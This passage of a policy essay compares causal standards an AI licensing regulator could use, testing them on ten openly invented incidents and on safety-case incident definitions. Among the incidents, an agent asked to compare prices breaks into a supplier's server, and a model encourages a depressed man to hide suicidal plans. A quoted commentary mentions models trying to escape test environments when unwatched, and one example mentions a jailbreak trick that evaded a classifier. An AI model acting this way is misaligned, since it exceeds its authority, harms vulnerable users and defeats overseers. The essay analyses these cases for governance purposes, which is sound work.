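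In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled for Zuchowicz's family. Ramakrishnan quotes Judge Calabresi as reasoning that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a court may find that the negligence caused it. The negligent party can then produce evidence that its negligence made no difference. Ramakrishnan considers this version of the rule especially favorable to plaintiffs.

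A regulator could apply the rule to the worm case. If leaving out a safeguard was careless because someone might get help with a worm, and someone did, the regulator could presume that the safeguard would have stopped him. But the rule doesn't help show that the criminal used model A. Nobody doubted the equivalent fact in Zuchowicz's case, that she had taken Danocrine.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) went further. A father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required sign warning that there was none. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. Likewise, an AI developer that fails to do legally required monitoring removes both a chance to stop a criminal and the evidence of what the criminal did.

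The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep records of testing, incidents and model behavior for at least six years after a model's release. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference"), even if the developer had not acted in bad faith. The ordinary federal rule for lost electronic records allows that inference only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

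The bill's inference applies only to the factors that make a model defective, such as poor testing or weak safeguards, and not to whether the model caused the harm. The six-year minimum period runs from the model's release, not from the interaction. If a developer released a model in January 2027 and a criminal used it in December 2032, the period would end a month later. A licensing law should start the period at the interaction for usage logs and at the model's retirement for test results.

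### The due-process objection

Developers can fairly object that under such rules they might lose a license over something nobody has proved. A company cannot easily show that its model did *not* help someone, especially if privacy law made it delete the logs. US courts weigh what the license holder would lose, the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest. A frontier developer would lose a great deal, and the risk of a mistake is high when the evidence against it is a writing style that two other companies' models share.

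Federal agencies also cannot shift the final burden of proof on their own. The Administrative Procedure Act generally places it on whoever asks for an order, unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court used that provision to strike down a Labor Department rule under which miners claiming benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. An AI regulator could probably require a developer to produce evidence, but it would need a statute to make the developer lose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

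The main reply is that the developer often holds the only records. The Future of Life Institute's bill describes developers' access to design choices, training data and test results as "functionally exclusive". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this opacity makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability. The paper cites aviation, where software makers must document their software throughout its life so that authorities can audit it. If a developer could defeat every case by keeping poor records, developers who kept good records would be easier to punish than those who didn't.

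Horse racing offers a workable precedent for making a license holder disprove fault. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a trainer's license for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. State rules presumed that the trainer had drugged the horse or failed to guard it, and let him prove otherwise. The Supreme Court accepted a temporary suspension based on that presumption, because the state had a reliable test and trainers control their horses. But it ruled for the trainer because New York had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing after the suspension took effect.

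An AI regulator could follow the same approach. It would first have to show, with stronger evidence than stylistic similarity, that the criminal probably used the model and that the developer had a relevant lapse. The developer would then have to explain, at a hearing held within weeks, why the lapse made no difference. The regulator should draw an adverse inference from missing records only if the developer had a legal duty to keep them, and only about the subject they would have covered. For example, a missing safety test is a reason to doubt the safeguards, but not evidence that a particular criminal was a customer.

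Only the developer has the records of its tests and safeguards, but the deployer may have the system prompt, and the police may have the laptop that shows the criminal found his correction on a hacking forum. If the regulator makes the developer disprove causation, it has to give the developer access to that evidence.

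## How does each standard change which incidents reopen a license?

A regulator's choice of causal test can decide whether it reopens a license, even when the evidence is complete. The tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same incidents. The ten incidents below are hypothetical, and their figures are invented. In each, the regulator is deciding whether to review the license of model A's developer.

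### Ten constructed incidents

1. **Public information.** A man poisons a colleague after A tells him what any reference book says about a common pesticide.
2. **Novice.** A man with no training writes a computer worm with A's help, and it wipes a clinic's records. In a trial, 10 of 100 similar people succeed with public sources and 30 of 100 succeed with A, a relative risk (RR) of 3. A's safeguards were weak, and rival models would have refused.
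3. **Expert group.** Skilled criminals use A to attack a payment company. Such groups succeed in 50 of 100 attempts without A and in 60 with it, an RR of 1.2, but each success does $100 million in damage instead of $20 million. A's monitoring flagged the account, and nobody read the warning. Rival models would have refused.
4. **Equivalent rival.** The facts match the novice's, except that model B would have helped him just as well.
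5. **Removed filter.** A deployer switches off a filter that its contract requires and sends A's developer false reports that the filter is running. An untrained user then gets help with a worm, again with an RR of 3. Rival models would have refused.
6. **Added skill.** A firm fine-tunes A on private data about pump controllers, and a customer uses the result to damage a waterworks. Attackers succeed in 2 of 100 attempts with public sources, in 2 with the original A stripped of its refusals, and in 60 with the firm's version. The firm could have used a rival model instead, and A's developer had no sign of what the firm was doing.
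7. **Untraceable copy.** A criminal repairs a worm with an open-weight model, releases it, and wipes his laptop. There is a 40 percent chance that the model was A, whose developer published the weights without testing A with its refusals removed.
8. **Agent.** A company asks an agent running on A to compare suppliers' prices. The agent breaks into a supplier's server and halts deliveries for a week. A's developer had skipped its tests for unauthorized access. Rival models did not break in when investigators gave them the same task.
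9. **Suicide.** A man who has been depressed for years, and has just lost his job, dies by suicide after months of conversations in which A encouraged him to hide his plans from his sister. The developer's system detected the danger many times, but the developer had assigned nobody to respond. Nobody can tell whether he would have died anyway.
10. **Foiled attack.** The facts match the novice's, except that police arrest him before he releases the worm.

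### Five rules applied

The regulator judges each incident under five rules:

- **But-for, no AI.** The harm would probably not have happened if no AI model had been available.
- **But-for, substitutes.** The harm would probably not have happened if only A had been unavailable.
- **Substantial factor.** A contributed more than trivially, even if the harm might have happened anyway.
- **Substantial factor plus.** In addition, the developer could have foreseen harm of this kind and could reasonably have stopped A from contributing to it.
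- **Uplift.** A at least doubled the attackers' success rate compared with public sources.

Every rule requires an actual harm and proof that, more likely than not, someone used A or a version of it. "Harm" means the event, whatever its size. The comparison also assumes that people without AI do as well as people with public sources, and that the regulator has reliable trial results, which it would rarely have.

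| Incident | But-for, no AI | But-for, substitutes | Substantial factor | Substantial factor plus | Uplift (RR of at least 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public information | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Novice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Expert group | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Equivalent rival | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Removed filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
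| 6. Added skill | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Untraceable copy | No | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9. Suicide | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10. Foiled attack | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Reviews opened** | **5** | **3** | **6** | **5** | **3** |

The uplift rule and the but-for rule with substitutes each lead to three reviews, but only the novice and removed-filter incidents lead to a review under both.

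All five rules give the same result for four incidents. They rightly trigger a review of the novice's attack and not of the poisoning. They also don't trigger one for the untraceable copy, because a 40 percent chance is not proof, or for the foiled attack, because nobody was hurt. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), most policy definitions of an AI incident, including the EU's, cover only harm that has occurred, but some also include events that could have caused harm. Under a broader definition, all five rules would trigger a review of the foiled attack.

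### Where the rules disagree

**Expert group.** The probability that this attack needed A is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 percent, so both but-for rules exclude it. The substantial-factor rules include it because A let the criminals do five times as much damage. No model can double the success rate of a group that already succeeds in more than half of its attempts, so the uplift rule with a threshold of 2 would exempt help to the most skilled attackers, however useful that help was.

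In the equivalent-rival case, the man would have used B without A, so the but-for rule with substitutes excludes his attack. The substantial-factor-plus rule includes it only because that rule depends on whether the developer could have stopped A from helping. If it depended on whether the developer could have prevented the harm, B would be a defense under this rule too, and the rule would open four reviews instead of five.

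In the **removed-filter** case, four rules open a review because the user would probably have failed without A. Only the substantial-factor-plus rule does not, because the developer had required the filter and could not reasonably have discovered the deployer's lie. If the filter had been optional, that rule would open a review too.

**Added skill.** The firm's data would have been useless without a capable model, so A is a but-for cause when the alternative is no AI at all. The other rules exclude the attack because the firm could have used a rival model, and because the original A gave attackers no advantage. The "no" under the substantial-factor rule is debatable, since an official could decide that A's general abilities contributed more than trivially. Hilbert describes a chain in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth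 deploys it, and a user does the harm. Proving each party's share of the harm in such a chain would be difficult, but none of the five rules requires it.

**Agent.** Nobody would have attempted this break-in without the agent, so relative risk can't be measured, and the uplift rule misses perhaps the clearest case of a model causing harm. Such events have already happened. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models.

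A license review needs only general foreseeability, though the developer might object that it could not have foreseen this particular break-in. Yao points out that a user cannot predict the sequence of steps an agent will choose, and that a developer cannot predict a particular false output. If the substantial-factor-plus rule required predicting the exact route, it would exclude nearly every harm caused by an agent. Yao accepts that foreseeing a general kind of harm can help establish a duty of care, but not that it can be used to divide fault among several parties, which a license review does not have to do.

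**Suicide.** Neither but-for rule is met because nobody can show that the man would have lived without A. The uplift rule isn't met because no researcher could ethically run the trial. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) describes the same difficulty in consumer law, where someone has to show that a chatbot's responses motivated a person to do something harmful. The substantial-factor rules avoid this difficulty because the conversations show what A contributed, even if other causes might have been enough.

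### Changing the assumptions

The totals depend on choices that a legislature might leave vague. The next table counts the reviews again, changing one assumption at a time. In the third column, the harm is the amount of damage rather than the event, so the uplift rule applies if A at least doubled the expected damage. In the last column, another company has released an open-weight model that would help any attacker as much as A does, but would not have broken into the supplier's server. The table also splits the uplift rule by baseline.

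| Rule | Original assumptions | Harm means amount of damage | Equally helpful open model exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, no AI | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| But-for, substitutes | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Substantial factor | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Substantial factor plus | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uplift over public sources | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Uplift over next best model | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The uplift rule benefits most from measuring damage. Per 100 attempts, the expert group's expected damage rises sixfold, from $1 billion (50 successes at $20 million each) to $6 billion (60 at $100 million each). The agent's break-in also qualifies, because there would otherwise have been no damage. A legislature that wants an uplift rule should therefore define uplift as an increase in expected damage.

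By contrast, the open model's release cuts the number of reviews under the uplift rule from two to none if the baseline is the next best model. Under the but-for rule with substitutes, only the agent's break-in would still lead to a review.

The substantial-factor totals look stable only because the officials' judgment stays the same. Decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, as Carro and Lagnado note, and officials' intuitions may differ. If officials treated every model that followed orders as a trivial cause, the substantial-factor rule would include only the agent and the suicide, and its total would fall from six to two without any change in the law or the facts.

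### Needless reviews and missed warnings

Finding which rule is wrong most often requires a standard for when a review is worthwhile. A reasonable one is that the review would uncover a lapse the developer could correct. Seven of the ten incidents meet this standard, all except the ones involving the public information, the removed filter and the added skill.

| Rule | Needless reviews | Missed warnings |
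|---|---|---|
| But-for, no AI | 2: removed filter, added skill | 4: expert group, untraceable copy, suicide, foiled attack |
| But-for, substitutes | 1: removed filter | 5: expert group, equivalent rival, untraceable copy, suicide, foiled attack |
| Substantial factor | 1: removed filter | 2: untraceable copy, foiled attack |
| Substantial factor plus | None | 2: untraceable copy, foiled attack |
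| Uplift over public sources | 1: removed filter | 5: expert group, untraceable copy, agent, suicide, foiled attack |

The substantial-factor-plus rule scores best, but that result is partly circular, since a rule about preventable contributions was always likely to match a standard about correctable lapses. The rule is also hard to use at the start of a case, because the regulator usually can't know whether the developer could have prevented the model's contribution until it has carried out the review that the rule is supposed to trigger.

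The plain substantial-factor rule does well partly because only one of the ten incidents involves a trivial contribution, and a real regulator would see far more of those. If criminals used a chatbot for something minor in 1,000 crimes a year, and officials mistook 5 percent of those contributions for substantial ones, they would open 50 needless reviews. The choice of examples is less likely to explain the warnings that the other rules miss. Skilled attackers, AI agents and suicides with several causes are ordinary parts of the problem, and each is missed by at least one of those rules.

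### How developers would respond

Every rule requires proof that someone used A. If the developer had deleted its logs, the novice's attack could have been as hard to trace as the untraceable copy, in which case a review that all five rules support would never have opened. Developers have the strongest incentive to delete logs under the substantial-factor rules, because officials need the conversation to judge how much A contributed to this particular worm. For a but-for or uplift finding, a billing record might show that the novice used A, and a trial could then supply the rest of the evidence.

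Requiring developers to keep logs is part of the answer, and so is rewarding them for candor. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points to aviation, where people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always get immunity from discipline. It also warns against reading too much into a low number of reports. A developer may have few to report because it trained its models not to try to escape their test environments, or because its models try only when nobody is watching.

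The rules that depend on a baseline would produce a different kind of evasion. A developer could run its own uplift trial with experienced participants, who do well without the model and so make its effect look small. Under the but-for rule with substitutes, it could also wait for a competitor to release an equally helpful model, which would excuse both developers.

If the rule depends on what the developer could have prevented, a developer has less reason to look for new safeguards, because it can say that none existed. Krook expects developers to defend themselves by showing that they followed industry standards, which are already emerging for adversarial testing, risk analysis and outside audits. That defense is fair only if someone independent of the developers wrote the standards. Krook also finds it awkward that companies confidently predict the benefits of AI while their lawyers argue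 that nobody could have predicted the harm.

### A staged rule

A regulator does not have to use the same threshold for every decision. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has a serious lapse, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is a lapse. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is better when

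*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

Suppose a needless review costs $5 million, and a missed warning leaves a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster, an expected cost of $20 million. The regulator should open a review whenever *p* is above 5/(5 + 20), or 20 percent. Now suppose that wrongly revoking a license costs the developer and its customers $2 billion, while wrongly leaving it in place costs $500 million. The regulator should then revoke only if *p* is above 80 percent. These figures are invented, but a review will nearly always cost much less than a revocation, so the threshold for a review should be lower.

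A staged rule could apply that idea to causation as follows. An incident in the last column could justify the step but would not require it.

| Step | What the regulator must show | Constructed incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Open a review | A reasonable possibility that the model contributed more than trivially to a harm or near miss | 9: all except public information |
| Impose conditions | More likely than not, the developer had a lapse that could let its model contribute to such a harm | 7: novice, expert group, equivalent rival, untraceable copy, agent, suicide, foiled attack |
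| Suspend | More likely than not, the lapse also let the model contribute substantially to an actual harm | 5: novice, expert group, equivalent rival, agent, suicide |
| Revoke | Clear and convincing evidence of the lapse and the contribution, and good reason to think that lesser measures would fail | None on these facts |

The staged rule opens a review for all seven incidents that deserve one. It also opens two needless reviews, of the removed filter and the added skill, but both should be short. The regulator could close the first after finding the deployer's false reports, and the second after testing the original model with its refusals removed. Revocation would become possible if, for example, the developer in the novice's case had concealed tests showing that its safeguards did not work.

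Two bills in Congress have some of this structure. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. An order can be limited to certain users or uses, and it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model unless it exempts them. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

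The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled in July, would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or return to an earlier version when there is evidence of a "credible risk". It could order a company to act only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, which a later review could use as evidence.

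That definition is ambiguous about damage in the same way as the uplift rule. The expert group's attack did $100 million in damage, but it would probably have done $20 million without A. If the definition covers misuse at all, the department would have to decide whether A caused the full $100 million or only the additional $80 million, which is below the threshold.

The best objection to a staged rule is that the low threshold for opening a review could become the threshold for every later stage. A developer may lose customers and investors while it is under review, so it may agree to conditions that the regulator could not have justified. It would then have no finding to appeal. The export controls of June 2026 make it plausible that officials would use an open review this way. A licensing law could reduce the danger by closing a review automatically after, say, 60 days unless the regulator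 publishes a finding, and by requiring the same finding for conditions the developer accepts as for conditions the regulator imposes. These limits would not help much against a regulator that kept opening new reviews. The FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order on materially the same facts, and a licensing law should apply that limit to reviews.

A low threshold also achieves little if nobody can investigate. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act would give its reporting office no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The AI Kill Switch Act does include subpoena power.

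### When an event weakens the developer's safety case

A regulator could ask whether an event contradicts what the developer said about the model before releasing it, instead of tracing a harm back to the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that gives a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write such reports.

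In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes using safety cases to define incidents. Before a public release, the developer would write a "national security case". Its main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the model cannot help a technical person without security training find and exploit software flaws. The evidence for that claim might be an uplift study in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

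After release, an incident would be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert intercept communications at critical infrastructure, then discovers the model coaching someone through such an attack on an electrical substation. The claim is false, so the developer must notify the government within 24 hours, even if the attack fails.

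The regulator still needs a baseline, because "meaningfully help" implies a comparison. But the developer has to choose the baseline before anyone knows which choice will be convenient. The trigger also includes near misses, as nuclear regulation does. In 2024 an American nuclear utility had to report that a secondary containment system at one of its plants had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown.

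Ortega argues that this definition is easier to apply than the OECD's, which counts an event as a serious AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or disrupted infrastructure. If a model is about to help flood a water plant's computers with traffic, the developer's staff may not know whether that could plausibly endanger anyone, but they can more easily check whether they had claimed it would not happen.

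In Ortega's hypothetical case, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write sophisticated phishing messages to an electricity grid's employees, presumably to bring the grid down. The developer's safety case had conceded that the model could help with a cyberattack, but claimed that its safeguards would withstand attempts to get around them. The event weakens that claim. The developer blocks the attacker, then calls the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack has not yet happened, and passes the attacker's details to the police.

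Twenty days later, after the danger has passed, the agency starts looking for the cause. It obtains the full record of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new trick that got past the classifier that screens requests and answers. Investigators vary the inputs to work out which parts of the trick mattered. The agency then orders every developer that had overlooked phishing to add it to its safety case, and requires developers to test new models against similar tricks. Nobody has to prove that the attacker needed the model or that the grid would have failed.

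The best objection is that the developer writes the claims, so a developer that thinks carefully about its risks and writes them down would face more reviews than one that doesn't. Suppose A's developer claims only that A, with its safeguards on, gives people without training no meaningful help in attacking computers. Of the ten constructed incidents, the novice, the equivalent rival and the foiled attack weaken that claim. If the developer also makes claims about experts, deployers, fine-tuning, agents and users in crisis, eight of the incidents weaken its claims. The untraceable copy might be a ninth, but Ortega leaves open-weight models for future research and does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

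Ortega acknowledges this incentive and suggests that the government review each safety case before release to ensure it includes broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". That would prevent the worst evasion, but it brings back the vagueness Ortega criticizes in the OECD's definition. Staff on call at night would again have to guess whether one clinic's lost records show that a risk was "unacceptable".

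A better solution is for people outside the developer to write some of the claims. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, recommends that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. If the experts predict that agents will break into other companies' servers, the developer has to answer them before release, and a later break-in clearly weakens its answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would have seven days to file a new report after determining that its earlier finding of acceptable risk "is no longer valid".

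"No longer valid" is a stricter condition than "weakens". Apollo Research (2025), where Ortega works, blurs the two in its summary of the proposal, defining an incident as a situation that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim. One successful trick for getting past the safeguards weakens the claim that they are robust, but the model may still be safe enough if the developer catches most attackers by other means. "Weakens" is therefore the better test for opening a review, and "no longer valid" is the better test for suspension.

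Clymer and colleagues would go further and have regulators revoke a certification immediately if new evidence invalidates the safety case. In the grid example, customers could lose the model because of a flaw that its developer might fix within days. Ortega's agency would only order improvements, which is the better first response. Revocation makes sense if the developer cannot repair its safety case, or if it knew the claims were false when it made them.
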